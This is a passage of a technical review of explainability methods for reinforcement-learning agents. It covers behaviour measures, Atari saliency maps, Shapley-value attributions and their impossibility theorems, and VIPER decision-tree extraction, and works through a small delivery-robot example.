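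It is harder to learn from the literature which methods work best. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places clearly within the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method for reinforcement learning, and the same number include a user study.

### Recurring behaviour as a missing target

Rachum and colleagues argue that all these schemes omit patterns of actions that recur across many episodes, which people often care about. One of their examples is a music recommender that works well except that it plays "The Final Countdown" for 10% of queries. Explaining one such choice would help little, because playing the song once isn't a problem. Explaining the whole policy would cover much that is unrelated to the song, and explaining one run might pick up coincidences specific to that run.

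They describe behaviour as having four properties. It consists of actions, it recurs in different episodes, it comes in degrees, and it is limited to certain situations or certain kinds of action. They then define a behaviour measure as any function

m: Π → ℝ

where Π is the set of policies and ℝ the real numbers. A higher value means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Tailgating, for instance, could be the average probability of not choosing to slow down, taken over a fixed set of observations in which another vehicle is close ahead.

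One measure of the delivery robot's tendency to recharge could be the probability that it stops on a clear road when its battery is low, minus the probability that it stops on a clear road when it is not. This gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The question "Why does the robot stop to recharge?" then becomes "Why is this number high?" The measure depends only on action probabilities, so it is the same for networks A and B.

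Explaining the value of a behaviour measure may require more access. Rachum and colleagues describe how to adapt three existing explanation methods, but do not build one. The first scores each training record by comparing the gradient of the behaviour measure with the gradient of the training loss on that record. The scores show which experiences strengthened the behaviour in a given round of training, but they miss any effect a record had by changing the agent's actions, and therefore the data it collected, in later rounds. The second looks for the smallest change to the policy that would bring the measure to a chosen level. The third divides the measure's value among the input features.

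To illustrate a measure, they trained an agent in a driving simulator and picked six situations in which its chosen action led to a crash two steps later. Their measure is the average probability of the action that caused the crash. They tracked it through training but left explaining it to future work.

The case for behaviour as a target is persuasive, but the formal definition is looser than the four properties. Expected return maps policies to numbers, so it qualifies as a behaviour measure even though it is not limited to a particular situation. One of the paper's examples compares the probabilities of two actions for a single observation, which is very close to explaining a single action.

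Choosing the observations is also difficult, as Rachum and colleagues acknowledge. A measure of overtaking based on a car 20 metres ahead could give a low score to a policy that overtakes just as often as others but pulls out at 10 metres. Overtaking also takes several actions at different times, which a good measure would have to combine. Because the set of observations is fixed, it may include situations that a policy never reaches, where the policy's action probabilities can be arbitrary.

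## Saliency maps of Atari-playing networks

A saliency map explains a single action by colouring the game screen most strongly where it mattered most to the network's output. Methods define this importance differently. Some change the screen and measure how the output changes, which makes them model-agnostic, while others trace the output back through the network's weights.

### Blurring the screen patch by patch

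Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a blurring method because they found gradient maps of Atari networks hard to read. Their networks receive one grey frame of 80 × 80 pixels at a time and carry a memory from step to step. To map a frame I, they take these steps:

1. Make a blurred copy of the frame, B.
2. Pick a point (i, j) and mix the blurred copy into the original around it, pixel by pixel: I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × B. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 with distance.
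3. Run the network on I′, leaving all earlier frames as they were.
4. Score the point by the change in the output:

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (zₐ(I) − zₐ(I′))²

5. Repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 runs of the network, and stretch the grid of scores to the size of the screen.

Here zₐ is the logit of action a, the score that the softmax turns into a probability. A second map replaces the logits with the network's estimate of the state's value. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because it mostly removes information, such as the ball's exact position, whereas a grey square would add new edges and colours.

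For the delivery robot, switching off a feature serves the same purpose as blurring pixels. When both features are on, switching off the obstacle lowers the probability of stopping from 0.9 to 0.7, and switching off the low battery changes nothing. With probabilities in place of logits, the formula gives the obstacle a score of ½(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04 and the battery a score of 0. Switching off both would give a score of 0.64, but a method that alters one patch at a time does not measure this effect. Similarly, if two ghosts block a corridor in Pac-Man, blurring either one leaves the other in place, so neither may seem important. Shapley values address this problem by averaging over combinations of features.

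As with explanations that cite Q-values, the method is model-agnostic only if the logits count as outputs. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so two networks with the same action probabilities can get different maps.

The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment with a known answer. In three games, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded an expert network's most likely move, and trained networks to copy the expert. They trained control networks with random hints. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but in all three games the maps differed clearly, with the hints standing out for the networks that relied on them.

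They did not check most of their other interpretations this way. In Pong, just before the network plays a winning shot, the map highlights its own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They infer that the network has learned a precise series of moves that beats this particular opponent. They may be right, but blurring the ball does not erase the network's memory of earlier frames, so the network could be relying on where it remembers the ball was. Changing the opponent would have been a more direct test. In Ms. Pac-Man, a map suggested that a weak network was not tracking the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that the network received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

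### Scoring only changes to the chosen action

The blur score adds up the changes for all actions, so a patch can score highly even if it has little to do with the action taken. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse by about the same amount, so earlier methods mark it as important. They also mark a black pawn whose removal improves a different bishop move.

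Their method is called SARFA, for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, and it needs Q-values. Let s be the state, s′ the altered state and â the chosen action. The first step turns Q-values into shares with a softmax and measures how much the chosen action's share falls:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

A change that affects all Q-values equally leaves the shares as they were, so Δp is near 0 for White's queen. The second step deals with the pawn. It applies the softmax to the other actions only, before and after the alteration, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the results. D is 0 if the alteration leaves the other actions' relative shares unchanged, and it grows as they shift. The saliency score S is then the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity K:

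K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is less than twice the smaller one, so S is low if either Δp or K is low.

If the softmax of the robot's Q-values gives the probabilities in its table, switching off the obstacle gives Δp = 0.2. The robot has only one other action, so D is 0, K is 1 and S is 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33. The battery again scores 0, so SARFA, like the blur method, misses the battery's influence when it alters one feature at a time.

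The second step matters only if there are at least three actions, and even then its effect can be small. Suppose the robot can also turn round, and altering some feature changes the probabilities of stopping, driving on and turning from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.54 and 0.06. Driving on and turning were equally likely before the change and now differ by a factor of nine, but K falls only to 0.73 and S to 0.31. The penalty is large only when K becomes small compared with Δp.

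SARFA maps also depend on the scale of the Q-values. Doubling the robot's Q-values of 5.9 and 4.1 leaves its choice unchanged but raises the share of stopping from 0.86 to 0.97, so two networks that behave identically can get different maps.

To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's scores matched the majority's choices better than the two earlier methods did, and its maps also helped other players solve puzzles. However, Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that this measures agreement with human reasoning, not fidelity. A program could find the right move by relying on pieces that no expert would mark.

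### Gradients and relevance propagation

The simplest saliency map that uses the network's weights scores each pixel by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that these maps are hard to read because the pixel changes that alter the output fastest often produce an image with no physical meaning.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works differently. It starts with the output for the chosen action, such as its Q-value, and divides that number among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each contributed. It then repeats this, layer by layer, down to the pixels. If neuron j has activity aⱼ and a connection of weight wⱼₖ to neuron k, its contribution to k is aⱼwⱼₖ. A common version, the z⁺-rule, keeps only the positive contributions, marked here with a plus sign:

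Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ × (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j. Every layer has the same total relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the Q-value.

Networks A and B, the two versions of the robot's policy with identical outputs, show how much the choice of method matters. With an obstacle and a low battery, the scores for stopping are:

| Method | Network A: obstacle | Network A: battery | Network B: obstacle | Network B: battery |
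|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability when the feature is off | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Relevance (z⁺-rule) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

In network A, the low battery acts only through a hidden unit that is inactive when there is an obstacle, so all the relevance goes to the obstacle. In network B, both features add directly to the output and a hidden unit subtracts the excess. The z⁺-rule ignores the subtraction and divides the 0.9 between the two features. The relevance scores therefore reflect a real difference in how the networks compute their answers, but anyone who took 0.39 to be the effect of removing the low battery would be wrong.

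In games with many objects, the z⁺-rule tends to mark most of the screen. *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, by Huber, Schiller and André, introduces a more selective "argmax" rule, which passes all of a neuron's relevance to its largest contributor. The method applies this rule in the convolutional layers, which come first in Atari networks and in which each neuron covers a small patch of the layer below. It keeps the z⁺-rule for the later layers and for the final step down to the pixels. Hiding all but the highest scores can have a similar effect, but a cut-off that worked for Space Invaders removed the player from the saliency map for Pac-Man.

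They also adapted the method to duelling networks, which compute an action's Q-value by adding the value of the state to the advantage of the action. The advantage is how much better the action is than the average action. Their maps show the relevance of these two parts in different colours, which is useful because a high Q-value may mostly reflect a good state, whichever action the network takes.

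In Space Invaders, the argmax maps marked the aliens at the edge of the formation, which the player can hit, and left out the shields. Huber, Schiller and André hypothesized from this that the shields may not be needed for an optimal strategy. Removing the shields from the game would be one way to test this.

### Moving the bricks

Researchers have often made stronger claims from such pictures. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes relevance maps of a network playing Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players open a tunnel at one side so that the ball can bounce above the wall. The paper interprets a cloud of relevance above the wall as clearly revealing this strategy.

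Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test the claims they base on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims about networks' behaviour in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those three the evidence was only more saliency maps from additional games.

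They then tested three claims themselves, using blur maps, gradient maps and maps that mask whole objects. To alter the game without producing impossible screens, they used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set each object's position and then draws the screen as usual. All their networks were trained with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and an estimate of the state's value together.

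The first claim was that a Breakout network had learned to aim at tunnels, because its saliency maps strongly highlighted them. If so, a tunnel should be salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues found that shifting the bricks left made the tunnel less salient, while shifting them right made it more salient. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Perhaps the network used the score to decide where to go next. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant, or made it count down. Every alteration reduced the network's reward, by varying amounts, but hardly changed the saliency of the score. For the object maps, the correlations between the change in reward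 and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. One enemy's correlation was −0.28, which fits the claim and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But when the researchers moved any of the five enemies closer or further away, its saliency barely changed.

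Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for establishing explanations. The experiments support this, although they do not show that the maps are wrong. A network may respond to tunnels only in places where they often appeared during training. In that case, a map that changes with the tunnel's position is accurate, and the mistake is to claim that the network responds to tunnels in general. The Amidar result supports the simplest reading of the maps, because the score was salient and altering it affected play, but the maps could not show how the network used the score. Huber and colleagues raise a related objection in their benchmark, which is that when a claim fails, this kind of test cannot determine whether the map was unfaithful or people misread it.

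### Randomising the weights

The benchmark tests the maps without relying on human interpretation, using Q-value networks trained on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states from each game. It compares five methods that alter the screen: the blur method, SARFA, LIME, simple occlusion (covering one patch at a time with a plain colour) and RISE, which covers many random regions at once.

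The first test, which Adebayo and colleagues devised for image classifiers, replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output layer backwards, and makes a new map after each replacement. If the map hardly changes, it cannot accurately show what the network learned. A map that does change passes the test because it depends on the weights, but it may still misrepresent what the network learned.

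Most of the methods passed. The exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the researchers randomized the output layer, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them did little to fix this, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the weights. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of adding up changes over all actions. However, the benchmark applied the score to Q-values, whereas Greydanus and colleagues designed it for action logits, so the weakness may be smaller in the networks they studied. LIME did badly on one of three measures of similarity, probably because it divides the screen into the same segments whatever the weights are.

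Access to a network's weights does not guarantee better saliency maps. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) tested whether argmax relevance maps of Pac-Man networks depend on the learned weights. The maps did, but not enough on the weights of the last, fully connected layers, so they do not distinguish well between the reasons for different actions.

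The benchmark's second test starts with a screen of solid black or random noise and uncovers it 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is faithful, the output should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. The researchers measured two outputs: the Q-value of the chosen action, which largely reflects how good the state is, and that Q-value minus the average over all actions, which reflects the choice between them. These are the averages for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

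| Map | Q-value, black start | Choice of action, black start | Q-value, noise start | Choice of action, noise start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Grey patches | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

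No method does well in every column. Black patches give the best Q-value result from a black start but do worse than a random map from a noisy one, and grey patches do the reverse. SARFA best explains the choice of action if its way of altering the screen suits the test. In Pac-Man, the other methods often marked the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at did. This makes sense because the score reflects something about how well the game is going but isn't needed to choose a move.

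These figures have limits. Results varied widely between states (the 3.08 in the table has a standard deviation of 3.2), and in Breakout LIME did best on most measures. The researchers also tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose each method's settings using the same kind of test on a small set of states. Even so, the reversal between black and grey patches is large enough to show that there is no single answer to which part of the screen mattered most. It depends on what replaces the hidden part and on whether the question is about the state or the action.

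### From single screens to whole training runs

More recent work averages maps to try to reach firmer conclusions. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to Atrey and colleagues' criticism by labelling the objects on 50 screens, adding up the relevance that falls on each object, and averaging the totals over the screens. They repeat this with the same screens throughout training, so any change must come from the network's weights and not from an object's size or colour.

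The researchers compared four training algorithms, training ten networks with each. In Breakout, networks trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN, both of which learn Q-values, ended up with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks. The figure was about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly, even though both scored about as well as QR-DQN. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN networks lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO networks played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the displayed score and the wall had no measurable effect on any group.

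In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned nothing, the networks still gave that ball some relevance. In trials where a network could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one with more relevance, but sometimes went for the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

This is better evidence than a striking picture of one screen, because the totals matched how the networks behaved when the researchers changed the game. Gradient maps and blur-type maps also showed the heavy reliance on bricks, so model-specific and model-agnostic methods can give the same result for whole objects even where they might differ on pixels. However, someone has to decide in advance what the objects are. Recolouring the bricks shows only that some networks depend on how the bricks look, not whether they use the bricks to aim at a tunnel.

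## Shapley values for a policy's decisions

When there is also an obstacle, changing one feature at a time gives the robot's low battery no credit for the decision to stop. Shapley values avoid this by measuring what each feature adds to every combination of the other features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone but any two do, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

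When the method explains a policy, the players are the input features, and v(C) is the network's output when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of features, |C| is the number of features in C, and the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. In other words, reveal the features one at a time in random order, and φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i appears.

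Take the robot with an obstacle ahead and a low battery, treat its four states as equally likely, and average over whatever is unknown:

| What is known | Average probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 |
| Obstacle ahead | 0.9 |
| Battery low | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the obstacle comes first, it adds 0.25 and the battery adds nothing. If the battery comes first, it adds 0.15 and the obstacle adds 0.1. The averages are 0.175 for the obstacle and 0.075 for the battery, which add up to the rise from 0.65 to 0.9.

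Switching the battery feature off measures its effect only when the obstacle is already known, and that effect is zero. The Shapley value also counts the order in which the battery is added first, where a low battery makes stopping more likely. Someone who wants to know whether a fresh battery would make the robot drive on still needs the result of switching the feature off.

### Four axioms and a choice they leave open

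The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the output with every feature known minus the output with none known.
- Linearity: if a new game is a weighted sum of two others, each contribution is the same weighted sum.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same credit.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets no credit.

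Nullity is independent of the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it follows from them. Dividing the total equally among all features satisfies the other three but still gives credit to a feature that has no effect.

The axioms do not determine what "unknown" means. If an unknown feature counts as switched off, the robot's starting point becomes 0.1, and the contributions become 0.5 for the obstacle and 0.3 for the battery. Both pairs of numbers are correct Shapley values, so an explanation has to include the baseline used.

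### SHAP and its model-specific versions

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, which is impossible for the 28,224 input pixels of an Atari network. SHAP, a Python package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the values instead. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe one of its model-agnostic methods, which amounts to these steps:

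1. Put the features in a random order and draw a random example from the data.
2. Build an input that has the actual values for feature i and everything before it, and the random example's values for the rest.
3. Build a second input that differs only in taking feature i from the random example as well.
4. Run the network on both inputs and record the difference.
5. Repeat many times and average the differences.

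Another version, the kernel method, fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs, as LIME does, but gives each set of features a weight chosen so that the sum's coefficients are Shapley values. Both versions use only inputs and outputs, so networks A and B, which produce the same outputs in all four states, get the same values.

Other versions use the model's structure to save time. TreeSHAP follows the branches of a decision tree and calculates the values without trying every set. DeepSHAP, made for neural networks, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, passes the difference back through the weights, and averages over several references. If the references are the robot's four states, DeepSHAP gives the exact values for network B, 0.175 and 0.075. For network A it gives 0.25 to the obstacle and 0 to the battery, because the battery acts only through the hidden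 unit, which is inactive both in the state to be explained and in every reference state with a charged battery. DeepSHAP's accuracy thus depends on the network's wiring, and not every method with "SHAP" in its name is model-agnostic.

### Combinations that never occur

The sampling steps can create impossible states. Suppose the robot's log contains only two states, which occur equally often: a clear road with a charged battery, and an obstacle with a low battery. The sampling version still runs the network on a clear road with a low battery, and assigns 0.25 to the obstacle and 0.15 to the battery. *ReShap* (2026), which uses Shapley values to help copy a policy into a readable surrogate, describes the same problem.

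The alternative is to average only over logged states that match the known features. Either feature then identifies the whole state, so each gets 0.2. However, this "conditional" version can give credit to a feature the policy ignores. A robot that ignored its battery and stopped with probability 0.9 for an obstacle and 0.1 otherwise would behave like the original robot in both logged states. Its battery would therefore also get 0.2. The sampling version, also called "marginal", correctly gives that battery 0.

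Beechey and colleagues mostly use the conditional version, because they consider a policy's response to an undefined state uninterpretable and say that networks rarely ignore a feature completely. Their choice makes sense for finding out what information a feature carries about the action, but the marginal version is better for finding out whether the network uses the feature, provided that the network's response to unusual states is meaningful.

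### Action, prediction and return

Before 2023, several researchers had applied SHAP to policies, and others had applied it to networks that estimate the value of a state. Beechey and colleagues pointed out that neither use explains how a feature affects the return the agent achieves. Their framework, SVERL, defines a separate v(C) for each of three quantities. Let s be the present state, and let p(s′ | C) be the fraction of the policy's visits that are to state s′, counting only visits to states where the features in C have the same values as in s.

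- Behaviour, the probability of action a: v(C) = Σ p(s′ | C) × π(a | s′), where π(a | s′) is the policy's probability of choosing a in s′.
- Prediction, the estimated value of the state: v(C) = Σ p(s′ | C) × V(s′), where V(s′) is the estimate for s′.
- Outcome, the return actually expected: v(C) is the expected return from s if the agent uses the averaged action probabilities for C whenever it is in s, and its normal policy everywhere else.

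Their 2025 paper works through a car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the second points left and gives it as 2 miles. The car obeys both. Each action costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10, with no discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route, but turning right at the second would take the car off the map. These are the contributions to the turn the car makes:

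| Quantity | First junction: direction | First junction: distance | Second junction: direction | Second junction: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Direction and distance always get equal credit because either one alone identifies the junction. At the first junction, the sign accounts for the right turn, lowers the predicted return from the average of 8.5 to 8, and does not change the return achieved.

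If there are only two actions and the agent does not return to the same state, the outcome contribution equals the behaviour contribution multiplied by the gap between the two actions' Q-values. The gap is 0 at the first junction and 10 at the second, so the outcome contributions are 0 and 2.5.

The link no longer holds when there are more actions. In one square of a grid world from the 2023 paper, knowing the agent's x coordinate raises the probability of the best action more than knowing y does. But knowing x also makes the worst action more likely, and the two coordinates contribute equally to the return. In one square of another grid world, y has a negative outcome contribution because knowing y alone makes a poor move more likely.

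An explanation of an agent's predicted return is easy to mistake for an explanation of its decisions. Beechey and colleagues describe a noughts-and-crosses agent that must block its opponent. Both sides play perfectly, so every game is a draw and the predicted return is 0 for every board position. No square therefore contributes to the prediction, not even the two holding the opponent's marks that make the block necessary. The outcome values, however, give those two marks the most credit.

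SHAP can also give misleading results when a policy outputs the number of its chosen action. SHAP averages the policy's outputs, and the average of actions 1 and 3 is 2, even though action 2 may be unrelated to either. Researchers can avoid this by using SHAP to explain the probability of each action instead.

Shapley values for behaviour, prediction and outcome are all model-agnostic if the value estimate counts as an output, but computing them requires different information or tools. Explaining behaviour requires action probabilities and a record of the states visited. Explaining prediction also requires value estimates. Explaining outcome requires a simulator, or enough recorded experience to estimate returns under a changed policy.

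Local contributions also do not always combine into a global explanation. Beechey and colleagues prove that, under the conditional version, each feature's contributions to behaviour and to prediction average exactly zero over the states the policy visits, because positive and negative deviations from the baseline cancel out. For outcomes, one can instead hide a feature in every state and measure the loss of return. In the grid world where y could do harm, this method gave contributions of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

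### The cost of an answer

Beechey and colleagues describe a small version of Minesweeper as close to the limit of what can be calculated exactly. It has a 4 × 4 board, two mines, 16 features and about 175,000 states. The one square whose number showed the second mine's location received the most credit for both the agent's actions and its return.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the long sums with trained networks. One network receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the policy's action probability. Because several states can look the same once masked, its best prediction is the average probability across those states, which is what v(C) requires. A second network learns to output every feature's contribution in a single pass. Explaining outcomes requires another network that estimates returns when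 the agent acts on partial information.

In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the networks' mean squared error fell below 0.01. That threshold is not very strict, since it allows a typical error of 0.1, which is more than the robot's battery contributes. Errors in the first network also made the later ones less accurate. In a variant for behaviour, the researchers replaced the first network with drawing one matching state at a time, which halved the training time and removed this source of error.

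Beechey and Şimşek also tried versions with up to 36 features, where an exact answer would involve about 69 billion sets of features. Training took about as many updates with 36 features as with 24, but they could not check the results against exact values. A low error for the second network shows only that it fits the first. One example looked sensible, because the largest contributions came from the three latest guesses, which were enough to narrow down the code, and the empty rows contributed almost nothing. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether such explanations help people.

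### What the impossibility theorems cover

Even exact Shapley values may not tell users what they want to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a user can infer from attributions how a model's output responds when a feature changes.

A simpler robot, whose only feature is its battery's charge, shows the difficulty. The charge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One policy stops with probability 0.5 at any charge, a second with probability equal to the charge, and a third with probability 1 minus the charge. At half charge, all three stop with probability 0.5, which is also each policy's average. The charge's Shapley value there is therefore 0 for all three, although the first policy ignores the charge and the other two respond to it in opposite directions.

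The main theorem generalises this example. It applies to attributions that are "complete", which is the efficiency axiom, and "linear", which here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Suppose a user wants to tell models whose output is flat near the present input from models whose output rises. Specificity is the chance of recognising a flat model, and sensitivity the chance of recognising a rising one, each taken for the worst model of its kind. For any rule that relies only on the attributions,

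sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1, so the attributions guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The theorem has three conditions. The feature must vary continuously in a neighbourhood of its present value, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that a feature with enough separate values would also do. The baseline data must include values outside that neighbourhood. The possible models must include ones that behave as specified near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, which holds for neural networks of moderate size. The proof changes the function far from the input to give the attribution any desired value. The original robot falls outside the theorem because its two features are true-or-false.

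| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Marginal SHAP, integrated gradients | Conditional SHAP, plain gradients, LIME |
| Inferences | Whether the output responds to a feature near this input; which direction of change would raise it; whether the feature is irrelevant there | How the difference from the baseline divides among the features |

This result does not directly cover the conditional version that Beechey and colleagues prefer, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it and left the proof to future work. By contrast, they prove that plain gradients do reveal whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change.

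A worst-case result does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could identify the useful direction of change and the features that mattered locally. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on images. None of these networks was a policy, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often attributions would mislead someone studying an agent.

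Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question before querying the model directly. In an example with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a relevant response over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a policy, such queries would establish how the action changes in one state, but not what happens after the new action.

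Later work has extended these results and looked for ways around them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that gradients and SHAP are both uninformative for complex classes of functions, but become informative if the user knows a limit on the function's complexity. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It adds that this is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes each model's Shapley values.

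That defence is sound within limits, since a Shapley value correctly answers the question that defines it. But Beechey and colleagues warn that the values do not reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning, and that users should test any explanation they base on them. Their own mistake supports this warning. In their 2023 paper, they accidentally swapped the x and y contributions in a taxi game and explained at some length why y should matter more than x. Their 2025 paper corrects the mistake and notes that the explanation had considered only some of the combinations of features.

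## Copying a network into a decision tree

Attributions explain a policy one decision at a time, whereas a surrogate policy is a simpler, readable policy trained to imitate the whole network. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, because a person can follow a tree from its first test to an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, the best-known method for making such trees, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They mainly wanted to prove that a policy is safe, which is much easier for a tree than for a network.

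### How VIPER builds a tree

The obvious way to copy a network is to record what it does and fit a tree to the record. But a tree that errs once may reach states that the network never visited, and the record says nothing about those. VIPER deals with this by running the tree itself, an idea it takes from DAgger, the imitation-learning algorithm of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. It works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this policy is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
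2. Query the network for the action it would take in each of those states.
3. Add the states and actions to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample from all the data, favouring states with a large gap between the best and worst Q-values.
5. Fit a new tree to the sample.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

Step 4 makes the tree most accurate in states where a wrong action could lose the most future reward. When the delivery robot has a clear road and a low battery, the Q-values are 5.9 for stopping and 4.1 for driving on, a gap of 1.8. With a charged battery, driving on delivers the parcel in two steps and stopping delays delivery by only one step, so the Q-values are 8.1 for driving on and 7.3 for stopping, a gap of 0.8. A recorded low-battery state is therefore more than twice as likely as a recorded charged-battery state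 to enter the training sample.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with an invented example, in which a network moves left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a reward. A copy that always moves left disagrees with the network only at the turning, but it gets no reward. Another copy always moves right, so it disagrees almost everywhere, yet it collects a reward at the other end that is only slightly smaller than the network's. Ranking the copies by how rarely they disagree with the network would put the one that gets no reward first.

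They prove that a different sum gives the right ranking. For runs of a fixed length, without discounting,

network's return − copy's return = Σₜ E[ V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state the copy reaches at step t, aₜ is the action it takes there, and V(sₜ) is the return the network would get from that state. Each term is the cost of one departure from the network's choice. VIPER does not know in advance which wrong action a tree will take, so it assumes the worst one.

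"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves a performance guarantee for a version of the algorithm that requires a convex loss function. Decision trees do not have one, so the guarantee does not cover VIPER itself. In practice, VIPER's weights allow smaller trees. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to get a perfect score in Pong, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967.

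### Between the two families

VIPER is model-agnostic in the sense that it does not use the network's weights or hidden activity. It would produce the same tree from networks A and B, the two versions of the robot's policy with identical outputs, apart from chance differences in sampling. But it needs more than a record of inputs and actions. It uses Q-values to weight the states, and it runs the trees in a simulator or the real environment.

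A network trained to estimate Q-values provides them directly. For a network that outputs action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability instead. This makes sense if training has tied the probabilities to the Q-values, but otherwise it can distort the weights. On a clear road, the robot's network gives its two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when the battery is charged, and 0.7 and 0.3 when it is low. The logarithms differ by 2.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so the charged state gets more weight even though the choice of action matters less there.

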